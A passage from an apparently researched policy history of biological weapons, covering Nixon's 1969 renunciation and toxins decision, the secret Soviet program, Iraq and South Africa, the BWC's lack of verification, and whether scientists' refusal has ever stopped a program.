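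The Pentagon was divided. It submitted its contribution so late that the deadline for the whole study slipped from September to October. Tucker and Mahan report that the department produced two papers that contradicted each other. Laird had told an assistant secretary that he wanted to hear from all the interested parts of the department and to be consulted on the main questions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, considered biological weapons reliable and an important part of deterrence. Laird wanted to keep only research and testing, for defense and to guard against technological surprise. The State Department advised its secretary to support Laird.

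By the time the NSC met on November 18, the Defense Secretary, the State Department and the president's scientists all opposed the Joint Chiefs. The State Department's published guide to the documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, describes the meeting as focused on chemical warfare, including the status of tear gas and herbicides. That may mean most of those present already considered the biological question settled. Nixon announced his decision a week later.

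This sequence closely fits Belfield's conditions for expert influence. The scientists had access to decision-makers, the subject was prominent, nobody senior had examined the policy for about fifteen years, and the scientists agreed with one another while the Pentagon was divided. But the Defense Secretary also wanted a change, for his own reasons.

### Nixon's reasons

Tucker and Mahan describe Nixon's reasons as military and political, not moral. NTI lists three reasons. Nixon thought biological weapons had little tactical value and were a poor deterrent compared with nuclear weapons. He hoped for good publicity that would deflect criticism of the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. He also hoped other countries would follow the US example.

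In his public statement, Nixon warned that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". In private he was thinking about credit. According to the diary of his chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could never have achieved this because people lacked confidence in him. Nixon also thought the announcement would give "our house liberals something to think about". Neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which suggests that neither saw giving up the weapons as much of a sacrifice.

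Nixon placed little value on the weapons, but they had not failed technically. The Army had completed a major series of field tests in the Pacific in 1968, and *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that the program ended just as it had reached fruition after 25 years. American officers had even considered using an incapacitating biological weapon in an invasion of Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. The weapons were dispensable because the United States had better ones. Biological weapons were slow and uncertain in their effects, which made them unsuitable for most battlefields, and nuclear weapons already threatened any enemy's cities with destruction.

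Meselson (2001), in *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, instead emphasizes that the program had shown the weapons could kill over large areas, but was also pioneering a technology that other countries could copy with relative ease. It therefore risked creating new threats to the United States without any offsetting benefit. Wright thinks this may have been the decisive reason. She notes that an analyst had made the same argument in 1964, and that Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, repeated it at a National Academy of Sciences symposium in October 1969. Swyter said that the spread of these weapons would reduce American power because the country would lose some of the advantage of its nuclear and conventional forces.

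These are two separate arguments. The first is that biological weapons are of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and the second is that developing them helps weaker countries catch up. Both appeal to a great power's interests, so a president could accept either without believing that using disease as a weapon is wrong.

### What Nixon kept

Scientists' condemnation probably did not decide which weapons the United States gave up, because the Nixon administration treated chemical and biological weapons differently, even though the 1967 petition and most of the public debate covered both. As early as the summer of 1969, Laird told his staff to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped together two different programs. The first decision in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put Nixon's policy into effect, was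 to abolish the term.

The distinction made it easier to give up the biological program and protect the chemical one. The armed forces wanted chemical weapons so that they could retaliate in kind if the Soviet Union used them in Europe. The threat of retaliation would force Soviet troops into the same cumbersome protective gear as American ones, removing the advantage of striking first. Nixon promised not to use lethal chemicals first but kept the stockpile, which the United States did not finish destroying until long after the CWC took effect. Wright points out that the United States also gave up little by promising not to use incapacitating chemicals first, since the only one in its arsenal was expensive and unreliable.

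The United States kept its lethal chemical weapons, which were more useful than biological ones, as we would expect if states decide by calculating their own interests. But lethal chemical weapons are an imperfect test of the scientists' influence, because many of the scientists did not insist on giving them up. The July conference had accepted the case for a limited chemical deterrent. The experts and the generals largely agreed on this point, so Nixon did not have to choose between them.

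Tear gas and herbicides are a better test, because American forces considered them useful in a war they were fighting at the time. The petition had asked the government to stop using chemicals against people and crops in Vietnam. The July conference warned that tear gas was increasing casualties there and weakening the psychological barriers against lethal gas. A majority of governments at the UN thought the Geneva Protocol prohibited both tear gas and herbicides, and only Australia and Portugal joined the United States in voting against a resolution that affirmed this. Nixon kept both. On the evening of the announcement, Meselson telephoned Kissinger to congratulate him and raised the remaining problem of chemical warfare. Kissinger said the administration was willing to talk but could not reach a major decision until the war was over.

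The use of herbicides ended sooner. In the summer of 1970, Meselson led a fact-finding trip to South Vietnam for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. His team photographed dead mangrove forests, gathered evidence of crop destruction, and showed its findings to the White House. In December 1970, a few days before the team published them, the administration announced that it would phase out the spraying.

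Of everything the scientists did in these years, this comes closest to making a government stop using something its forces valued. The timing strongly suggests that the White House wanted to act before the report came out. But the government had already suspended one of the main herbicides over safety concerns and was withdrawing troops from Vietnam. By then, American planes had sprayed almost a tenth of South Vietnam. The scientists may well have hastened the end of the program, but this was late in the war, when spraying mattered less to the armed forces than before.

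### The toxins test

Nixon's November statement did not mention toxins. Because toxins come from living things but cannot reproduce or spread from person to person, officials could reasonably classify them as either biological or chemical weapons. The omission led to a short, well-documented dispute among Nixon's advisers.

Guhin advised Kissinger in December to treat toxins as chemicals and to decide the program's future on its military utility. DuBridge agreed that toxins were chemicals. On December 31 Kissinger ordered a second review, in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, of both the utility of toxins and the effect on America's international position. The review produced three options: keep the right to make toxin weapons by any method, keep only the right to make them by chemical synthesis, or renounce them altogether.

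The second option would have banned the weapons the United States had while preserving the right to develop the same toxins synthetically. This was a little odd, since the country could not yet synthesize the toxins it was interested in. DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, called it the soundest way to carry out Nixon's policy and thought it would satisfy most critics. Laird supported it too, as did Kissinger's paper for the president. Smith (1970), the director of the arms control agency, preferred to renounce toxins completely, arguing that either of the other options would undermine the November announcement and could be politically damaging.

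| | Biological weapons, November 1969 | Toxins, February 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Keep an offensive capability | Keep the right to make them by any method |
| Defense Secretary Laird | Keep research for defense and against surprise | Keep the option of synthesized toxins |
| Science adviser DuBridge | Renounce them and destroy the stocks | Keep the option of synthesized toxins |
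| State Department | Support Laird's position | Renounce them completely |
| Nixon's decision | Renounce them and destroy the stocks | Renounce them completely |

Meselson sent Kissinger his own paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, in January 1970. He argued that the military need for toxins was "no more than marginal", because existing nerve agents were better in almost every important respect. He also warned that countries without nuclear weapons might be tempted by toxins. In the last section, on the president's authority and credibility, he quoted a Washington Post editorial saying that Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

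Nixon overruled his national security adviser, his Defense Secretary and his science adviser on this question. Tucker and Mahan explain that he did so because the public would not accept a distinction between a disease caused by bacteria and the same disease caused by their poison. On military grounds alone, the cautious choice would have been to keep the research option, as most of his senior advisers recommended. People's revulsion at the use of disease as a weapon affected the outcome, so this decision is the best evidence in the American case that a norm can override official advice.

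Meselson's own account supports this interpretation. He told Statecraft that, according to Kissinger, the section on credibility was the only part of the paper that mattered to Nixon. Statecraft itself says that Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man". But the interview took place more than fifty years later, and Meselson misremembered some details. He said the paper contained nothing about a lack of military utility, but the surviving text discusses the subject for several pages and makes it the first conclusion. He also misquoted the editorial. The State Department and the arms control agency had made much the same argument about credibility through official channels, and members of Congress had complained about the omission of toxins. Meselson's paper probably helped, but Nixon could have heard the argument from several sources.

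The norm also faced little opposition. The toxin program was small, and the Joint Chiefs thought only one of its toxins, an incapacitant, deserved more research. Kissinger's account, as Meselson retold it, ended with a coarse remark to the effect that nobody cared about toxins anyway. Nixon had publicly committed himself less than three months earlier and enjoyed the praise, so keeping toxins would have made him look insincere. Public revulsion was enough to end a marginal weapons program when the president's reputation was already at stake, but it had not been enough to stop the use of tear gas in Vietnam.

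The decision also did not constrain everyone in the government. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's orders.

### How much credit do the scientists deserve?

*Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, by Cross and Klotz, gives the version most flattering to scientists. In their account, Meselson visited Fort Detrick and met Kissinger by chance. Kissinger took Meselson's reports to Nixon, who "became convinced by Meselson's argument" and ended the program. The Future of Life Institute uses a similar version in its case for banning autonomous weapons.

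Much of this version seems to come from Meselson himself, since only he could have known what he thought at Fort Detrick or what Kissinger told him in private. Several retellings of his memories are not independent evidence. Cross and Klotz do not rely on the story for their general explanation. Later in the same paper, they argue that states accepted the ban because they believed the weapons had no military utility, and that a weapon with no practical value is easy to renounce.

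Wright was more cautious, writing in 1990 that Nixon's precise reasons "remain obscure". To her, the decision looked partly like a compromise that satisfied critics by giving up the least useful weapons while protecting the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. She also thought the government might have been responding to biologists' fears about the military use of their science, and cited later Senate testimony in which Fred Iklé, by then director of the arms control agency, raised this concern. The papers released since then mostly support her emphasis on utility and politics. They also show the roles of Laird and the science panel, about which little was known at the time.

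The government's records contain some direct evidence of Meselson's influence. In their telephone call on November 25, he asked Kissinger whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together. He was being polite to a friend, and he credited the paper with political usefulness more than with changing anyone's mind. He added that working quietly had made it hard for opponents to mobilize. If he was right, working privately was more effective than a second public campaign might have been. Meselson himself warned Statecraft's interviewer that "you can't really be sure why things happen in the world".

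Meselson had made essentially the same case since 1963, but it failed under Kennedy and Johnson, even after it had gathered 5,000 signatures. By 1969 the Army's accidents had turned the weapons into a scandal, a new president had no stake in the old policy, and the administration needed something to offer critics of the Vietnam War. The scientists' argument could not have produced the decision without those changes.

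It is harder to say whether the United States would have made the same decision without the scientists. Laird would probably have asked for a review anyway, and it would probably have shown that the weapons were of little use. But governments often keep weapons of little use, at least for a while, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep these. Britain and France had let their programs shrink quietly as money went elsewhere. The United States could have done the same, cutting the budget without renouncing anything or destroying its stock. The science panel, made up of respected experts who knew the secret details, clearly recommended that Nixon do more. It seems likely that the scientists made the renunciation quicker and more complete. Because the renunciation was public and unconditional, the later treaty was easier to negotiate.

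The scientists' influence also depended on which arguments they made. Meselson objected on moral grounds, writing that adding "hitherto reviled means" to the violence people already tolerated would be a backward step. But the arguments that recur in the government's papers are practical: biological weapons added nothing to a nuclear deterrent, and developing them would help weaker countries threaten the United States. Laird and Nixon could accept both arguments without sharing the scientists' other views.

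The same reasoning could lead a country without nuclear bombs to the opposite conclusion. If biological weapons were dangerous because they offered such countries destructive power, those countries had a reason to want them. Even a nuclear power might disagree about their value. The Soviet Union expanded its own program, and its officials reportedly believed the American renunciation was a hoax.

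## Did the Biological Weapons Convention restrain states that wanted the weapons?

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and signed it on the day it opened for signature, April 10, 1972. Its leaders had already secretly approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the approval to the end of 1971, under the Communist Party leader Leonid Brezhnev. The program became illegal when the treaty took effect in 1975, but it continued for at least another 17 years.

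The Soviet program had begun in 1928, and by the late 1960s it faced some opposition within the government. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) draws on Raymond Zilinskas's work with Milton Leitenberg, which included interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists. It describes a faction in the Defense Ministry that thought the program ineffective and saw no need for biological weapons when Soviet nuclear forces were growing. Nixon had accepted much the same argument in 1969, but Soviet leaders rejected it, and most accounts attribute their decision to a scientist.

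### Ovchinnikov's proposal

The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. He was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, and he also advised the commission that oversaw the arms industry. Soviet research in his field was far behind the West's. Stalin and Khrushchev had let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics until 1964, and most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

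Ovchinnikov wanted the money to catch up, and Zilinskas thinks he concluded that the quickest way to get it was to promise weapons. He is said to have remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the committee a memorandum saying that national defense required using the new biotechnology in weapons. His model was a physicist's letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. Other senior academicians, including the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, probably supported him.

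Ovchinnikov's main ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the biological program since the 1950s and needed an answer to its critics. He could tell them that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left most of them to the Defense Ministry, so the two men had few people to persuade. Zilinskas adds that the Soviet Union may have wanted the weapons for use against China. Soviet troops had fought Chinese forces on the border in 1969, and nuclear weapons would have been a politically risky way to stop a huge Chinese army. In his account, Brezhnev may also have wanted a new weapons program to satisfy colleagues who opposed better relations with Washington.

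The evidence about Ovchinnikov is mostly secondhand. The government's papers on the decision remain secret, and the man who described the memorandum had never read it, but knew of it from friends at the Academy. The remark about drugs may be apocryphal. But almost all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind the expansion. The current director of his old institute also credits him with convincing the country's leaders, though the director calls the work "biosecurity".

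If these accounts are right, scientists influenced Washington and Moscow in similar ways. Some officials in both capitals already doubted that the weapons were worth having, and respected scientists with access to the leadership helped settle the matter. The American advisers recommended giving the weapons up, while Ovchinnikov, whose field stood to gain, recommended building more. Several former scientists said he had little interest in weapons research itself and valued it for the power and funding it brought him.

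### The program and its cover

A 1973 decree established Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that disguised the expanded program. Many of its sites also made medicines and veterinary products. According to Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, about 30,000 of its employees worked on weapons. The rest of the program's 65,000 people worked for the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and other bodies, and five institutes of the Academy of Sciences took part. The program had 40 to 50 facilities in all. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight plants that the government held in reserve, ready to begin production if a major war with the United States seemed likely.

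The purpose of the Soviet weapons is surprisingly unclear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, described plans to attack American cities with long-range missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for such missiles, and concludes that the existing weapons could have reached Europe and China but almost none of the United States. Cross and Carus note that there is very little information about Soviet plans for battlefield use, and they question whether the armed forces ever developed any. The largest biological weapons program in history may have owed more to the ambitions of scientists and officials than to military demand. That would be evidence against the idea that military utility decides which programs survive, at least in a state where so few people could question the spending.

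### Did American disinformation encourage the expansion?

From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's renunciation, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. By then, Ovchinnikov had probably written his memorandum, and the Soviet leadership was close to a decision.

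Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the disinformation operation "a horrendous mistake" in their joint history. In *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists summarizes their view that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief in a secret American program. Two years after the book came out, Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the decision, based on his interviews with former officials and senior scientists. He also noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the disinformation.

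Those papers are weak evidence about the decision because the first of them dates from 15 years later. The interviews are better evidence, but Brezhnev and Ovchinnikov had died long before anyone could ask them. The disinformation could have helped Smirnov win over doubters even if it was not the reason he and Ovchinnikov wanted the program.

Soviet officials had other reasons to disbelieve Nixon. All the scientists from secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard at KGB briefings that the American program continued. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth, but intelligence officers routinely exaggerated American threats because it helped the military get money. Nixon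 had renounced the weapons without any system for verification, so a skeptical Soviet general had no reliable way to find out whether the American program had ended.

### The defectors and the pressure on Moscow

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. From 1984 the United States used its annual compliance reports to accuse the Soviet Union of violating the BWC. In 1986 the Soviet ambassador assured a review conference for the treaty that his country had no biological weapons and did no work on them.

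In *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, Leitenberg (1996) attributes the program's eventual exposure essentially to one defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major weapons laboratory. Pasechnik reached Britain in 1989 and described the program to British and American officials. In March 1990 the two governments formally asked Moscow to end it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their officials raised it with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times.

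Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that there was a program, though Politburo documents prove he knew of it. Since November 1986 the leadership had been discussing a plan to destroy the weapons stockpile and keep everything else. Smithson, relying on Alibek, reports that in 1987 Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan for new weapons and production plants. He had overcome the generals' resistance on nuclear and conventional arms, but they habitually lied to him about biological weapons. Leitenberg notes that Western pressure came when Gorbachev's hold on power was weakest.

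Boris Yeltsin took over in January 1992 and, under American pressure, publicly conceded "a lag in implementing" the treaty. In April he banned any work that violated it. Russia badly needed Western help, and the US Senate had required a commitment to comply with arms control agreements in return for money to dismantle Soviet strategic weapons. But Yeltsin kept the military officials who had run the program, although they had advised him to continue it and he had promised to dismiss them.

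Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and he and other defectors indicated that the work had not stopped. That September, Russia accepted a Trilateral Statement with the United States and Britain, which provided for visits to suspect sites in all three countries. Western inspectors visited Russia's nominally civilian sites in 1993 and 1994 and found a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose". In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open the Defense Ministry's laboratories as well, but the visits planned for that August did not take place, and the negotiations ended in 1996. Three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

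American and European aid later helped convert the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, and Leitenberg is satisfied that they went on to do legitimate civilian work. Smithson writes that the economic collapse of 1991 also nearly halted the most advanced weapons research. Nobody outside Russia can say whether the military part of the program ended, and the Russian government again denies that an offensive program ever existed.

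### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not a full member while its program ran. It gave up a first attempt in 1978. Smithson dates the second to 1983, and Poor Toulabi dates it to 1985. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, Saddam Hussein wanted another way to deter Israel, which he believed had biological weapons. Iraq also began using chemical weapons against Iran in 1983, and Saddam came to believe they had won him the war. A university professor's proposal set the biological program's direction, and about 500 people eventually worked on it.

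Saddam seems to have valued biological weapons mainly for the fear they caused. He told his officers in 1984 that threatening an enemy with a terrible weapon could achieve more than using it. Meselson had worried that the weapons would appeal to weaker countries for this reason, and the American renunciation did nothing to reduce that appeal.

Iraq's program ended because the country lost the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to disarm and sent inspectors from a new body, the UN Special Commission. Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Iraqi program, like those of Rhodesia and South Africa, largely to regime change. That can't be right for Iraq, since Saddam stayed in power until 2003. Iraq's defeat also led it to ratify the BWC, which it did only after the war, at the Security Council's request.

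South Africa had been a full member of the treaty for six years when its armed forces started Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological program, in 1981. A military doctor, Wouter Basson, ran it through front companies. Like most biological programs since the Second World War, it was designed more for covert killings than for the battlefield, and its targets were opponents of white minority rule. The government dismantled it after about 12 years, when majority rule was about to bring those opponents into office and foreign governments were pressing for its closure.

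Rhodesia also began its program after the treaty opened, but no other country recognized it as a state, so it could not have joined. Of the three governments that started new programs, only South Africa's broke a treaty that fully bound it.

### Why the treaty had no inspections

The first British draft of the BWC banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection in any arms control agreement until 1986, so insisting on it would probably have prevented a treaty.

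The United States also had less reason to insist on inspections because it had already disarmed. In most arms negotiations, a government offers to give up its weapons if the other side does the same and lets inspectors confirm it, but Nixon's unconditional renunciation left him nothing to trade for inspections. His advisers' low opinion of the weapons also made Soviet cheating seem less dangerous. The CIA reported in 1969 that the Soviet military was skeptical of biological weapons, which was partly true at the time but a poor guide to what Brezhnev approved two years later.

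The Soviet Union could veto any Security Council action on a complaint, so in practice the treaty depended on intelligence agencies and defectors.

Members tried to add verification to the convention in the 1990s. After their experts identified possible measures, they set up a group in 1994 to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete compromise text, under which members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted visits to them. In July the new Bush administration rejected it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American biodefense programs and drug companies. The group worked by consensus, so it could not go on without the United States. That December the Americans proposed ending the group's mandate,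 and a review conference broke up without agreement.

The American objection had some basis, since biological research is dual-use and a cheating state could leave its secret sites off the list. Smithson argues that the inspectors in Iraq disproved the conventional wisdom that biological inspections cannot work, because they uncovered a program hidden among ordinary laboratories and factories. But they had far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, in a country that had just lost a war, and Iraq still did not admit to making the weapons until 1995. The visits to Russia also produced useful information, until the government began restricting what visitors could see. Routine visits would probably have made large programs like the Soviet one riskier, but had less effect on a small one like South Africa's.

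### What the treaty may still have achieved

Cross and Carus count a peak of ten active programs in the late 1970s, after the treaty took effect. If membership had quickly changed what governments did, the number should have fallen by then. The exact peak is uncertain, because Poor Toulabi's stricter list has at most six countries with a program in those years. Cross and Carus must be counting several that Poor Toulabi thought too poorly documented. Neither count shows that the treaty led governments to close existing programs.

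The number did fall later, and the treaty's defenders point to the programs that never started. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. The treaty may well deserve it, but the evidence is mostly the absence of new programs, which could have other explanations.

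There is better evidence that the ban affected how states ran their programs. Cross and Carus themselves infer from the near-universal secrecy that norms and agreements matter to governments, which hide this work for fear of the political consequences. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet program was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. As a result, very few officers on the General Staff knew it existed. An army can't easily plan or train with a weapon its commanders have never heard of, so secrecy may have made the Soviet arsenal less useful than its size suggests. Secrecy also helps keep a program small. But Britain, France and Canada hid their programs before any treaty banned possessing the weapons, so the BWC can't account for all of the secrecy.

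The treaty's clearest effect was to give other governments grounds for complaint. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a promise, and Congress could make aid conditional on compliance. Without the BWC, Gorbachev could have answered that the weapons were legal, as the Soviet Union's chemical weapons still were. The pressure led to an admission, a decree and some inspections when the government was nearly bankrupt, but it had achieved very little with the same government a few years earlier.

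### Accusations and negotiations now

In its April 2025 compliance report, the US State Department (2025) discusses China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, all four of which are members of the BWC. According to Cross and Carus, the department found that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs, that Iran still intends to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes, and that some Chinese activities raise compliance concerns. The department describes North Korea's program as "dedicated, national-level" and dates its capability to at least the 1960s, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). According to the Washington Times (2025), the department also accuses China's military of using AI in 2024 as it continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses.

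These accusations come from one government, the United States, whose earlier claims about Libya's biological program turned out to be wrong. Even if all four are correct, the number of programs is low by historical standards. But a member state that wants the weapons still runs little risk of an inspector finding them.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to try again to strengthen the treaty, including on verification. It missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, as CBW Events (2026) reported. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of its final report. But the group decides by consensus, and any delegation can withdraw its agreement if the whole report fails. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on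 verification. Members also disagree about export controls. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse risky transfers.

The group's last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and a review conference will take up the results in 2027. Even if the group succeeds, inspections would not start soon, because the draft proposes another working group on verification, and delegates have been arguing over what that group may discuss.

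## Could scientists stop a program by refusing to work on it?

Inspections of biological laboratories are years away at best, but a government that wants biological weapons still needs people to make them. Refusal could stop a program only if few others had the refusers' skills and the state could not soon train replacements. The scientists would also have to know what their work was for, since someone who believes a weapons project is vaccine research has no reason to refuse.

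### Scientists as founders

In several countries, scientists themselves proposed the weapons. During the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber urged German generals to use poison gas, though some of them disliked the idea. In April 1915 he went to the front near Ypres, in Belgium, to oversee the first large chlorine attack. The younger scientists who joined his gas unit included James Franck, Gustav Hertz and Otto Hahn, who all later won Nobel Prizes, as did Haber.

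Haber wanted to drive enemy troops out of trenches that artillery could not clear. The founders of biological programs seldom had such a definite military purpose, and some programs started before anyone looked for one. The decisive advocates listed by Cross and Carus include Frederick Banting, the co-discoverer of insulin, who was influential in Canada and Britain; the bacteriologist Paul Fildes in Britain; the army doctor Shiro Ishii in Japan; and the microbiologist Ira Baldwin and the drug company head George Merck in the United States.

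*The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021), a history of the scientists in the American germ weapons program, reports that most American officers in the 1930s thought germs would make impractical weapons. Leon Fox, an Army doctor, argued in 1933 that modern military medicine would defeat such weapons. By the fall of 1941, scientists at the National Academy of Sciences were secretly working with the military to find out whether the weapons could be made practical. In December 1942 an Army colonel summoned Baldwin, who had been helping to produce penicillin and artificial rubber for the war, to a meeting at the Academy. Baldwin was shocked by what he heard, but he became the program's first scientific director.

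Fear of Germany helped the American advocates. Allied intelligence analysts reasoned that a country with so many skilled biologists must have a biological program, though Cross and Carus think such reports justified the American effort more than they caused it. Hitler had actually banned the weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University writes in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (a collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues) that he kept the ban even when Germany was losing the war and its scientists were warning him about Allied work. The SS pursued offensive research against his orders, but Germany never produced a biological weapon. It had plenty of capable scientists, so the restraint came from Hitler rather than from them.

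### How states filled the posts

Most biological programs employed fewer than 100 people, so a state could staff one even if nearly the whole profession disapproved. If a country had 5,000 suitable biologists and 98% of them refused, the remaining 100 would be enough. Only the largest programs, such as the American and Soviet ones, needed so many people that a widespread but incomplete refusal might have hurt them.

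Many scientists joined weapons programs in wartime out of patriotism. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, in *Can Scientific Codes of Conduct Deter Bioweapons?*, writes that tens of thousands of microbiologists worked in secret state programs during the twentieth century and that very few recanted. She attributes this largely to isolation. The staff lived among colleagues who did the same work, sheltered from outside criticism, and saw themselves as patriots in wartime and dedicated government employees in peacetime. At Ishii's main center in occupied Manchuria, scientists from Japan's best medical schools lived comfortably near prisons that supplied Chinese captives for their experiments. Decades later, some of them said they had not felt they were doing anything wrong, even while dissecting living people.

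After 1945 many American microbiologists kept working for the military, for reasons that Vogel says ranged from patriotism to money. They accepted that secrecy would often prevent them from publishing. Their profession was also poorly positioned to enforce a norm against the work. Several presidents of its main society had connections to biological warfare research, and prominent microbiologists who advised the military helped curb dissent among their colleagues.

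South Africa recruited scientists for Project Coast without a war on the scale of the Second World War, and they were free to turn the jobs down. Gould's (2005) *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981–1995* draws on interviews with many of these scientists, whom she first encountered as an investigator for the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Some joined for the salaries or out of curiosity, and others because their previous work bored or frustrated them. Most sympathized with the apartheid government and believed that the country was under threat. The front companies also took on commercial work, which let staff pursue their own research interests. Gould noticed that her interviewees wanted to present themselves in a particular light, so the less flattering motives probably mattered at least as much as they admitted.

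Some of these scientists knew exactly what the program was for when they joined. Others knew very little. Some chemists directed the large-scale production of addictive drugs without knowing why the military wanted them.

The Soviet Union had a more elaborate system for hiding the purpose of the work from its scientists. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 former Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of clearance. Most recruits came from leading universities and thought they had taken ordinary research jobs on viruses or bacteria. They found it odd that they could not talk to the scientists in neighboring laboratories. At the second level, officials told them that their research would help defend the country against an aggressive American program. They did not learn that the work was offensive until the third level, and at the fourth they received details of specific weapons.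 Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

By the time these scientists knew enough to object, they had signed secrecy agreements and were living in closed cities that did not appear on maps. The KGB spied on them constantly. They also stood to lose good pay, access to special shops, and holidays in places closed to other citizens.

### When scientists objected

Smithson reports that many Soviet scientists objected to the work but felt they could not quit without extreme consequences. One threw up within minutes of learning that the research was part of a weapons program. They had no independent newspaper or legislature to complain to. Pasechnik and Alibek got out by leaving the country. They damaged the program by describing it to foreign governments, and the loss of their labor seems to have mattered much less.

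Scientists in South Africa could leave far more easily, so their behavior is a better test of whether a researcher norm restrained anyone. Gould found that few protested or left voluntarily. In 1983 a group of South African war resisters used inside information to allege that the armed forces had a large chemical program, but the program continued for another ten years. Gould thinks American and British intelligence had ample opportunity to detect it during that time, but the American government did not press South Africa to close it until 1993, when a new and less predictable government was about to inherit it.

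Scientists who blew the whistle on biological weapons programs were extremely rare. Guillemin writes that none took the risk, but this overlooks the Soviet defectors.

Theodor Rosebury, a microbiologist at Columbia University, helped start the American biological weapons program and became its best-known dissenter. In 1942 he co-wrote a report suggesting promising lines of research to the National Academy's scientists, and he worked at Detrick during the war. By January 1948 he was lecturing in New York on "Bacterial Warfare and the Problem of Peace". The program continued for two more decades without him. Vogel says scientific critics helped end it in 1969, but they did so by campaigning, and they were at a disadvantage because they did not always have access to the secret information they were arguing about. The usual explanations of Nixon's decision to end the program do not include a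 shortage of willing scientists.

None of the case histories describes a program that closed because its staff walked out, and every known closure has another explanation. Some refusals have surely gone unrecorded, though, because a scientist who turned down a secret job could not easily talk about it afterward. If a government dropped a planned program because nobody suitable would run it, historians might never find out.

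Collective promises had a similar problem. The biologists and chemists who signed the 1987 pledge promised not to work "knowingly" on the weapons. The United States had ended its offensive biological program almost twenty years earlier, so American signatories had none to abandon. The Soviet Union still had one, but its junior scientists often did not know enough about their work to refuse it.

After the Bush administration rejected the inspection protocol for the BWC in 2001, member states turned to voluntary measures, including codes of conduct for scientists. In 2005 an international network of science academies published principles for such codes, which 68 national academies endorsed. Under the principles, scientists should foresee harmful uses of their research and report any violation they witness to the authorities. Guillemin accepts that codes can raise awareness but thinks legal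 restraints would do more, because scientists are susceptible to pressure from their employers. The Soviet program supports her view, because the authorities who would have received a scientist's report were in charge of the program.

### The limit set by hands-on knowledge

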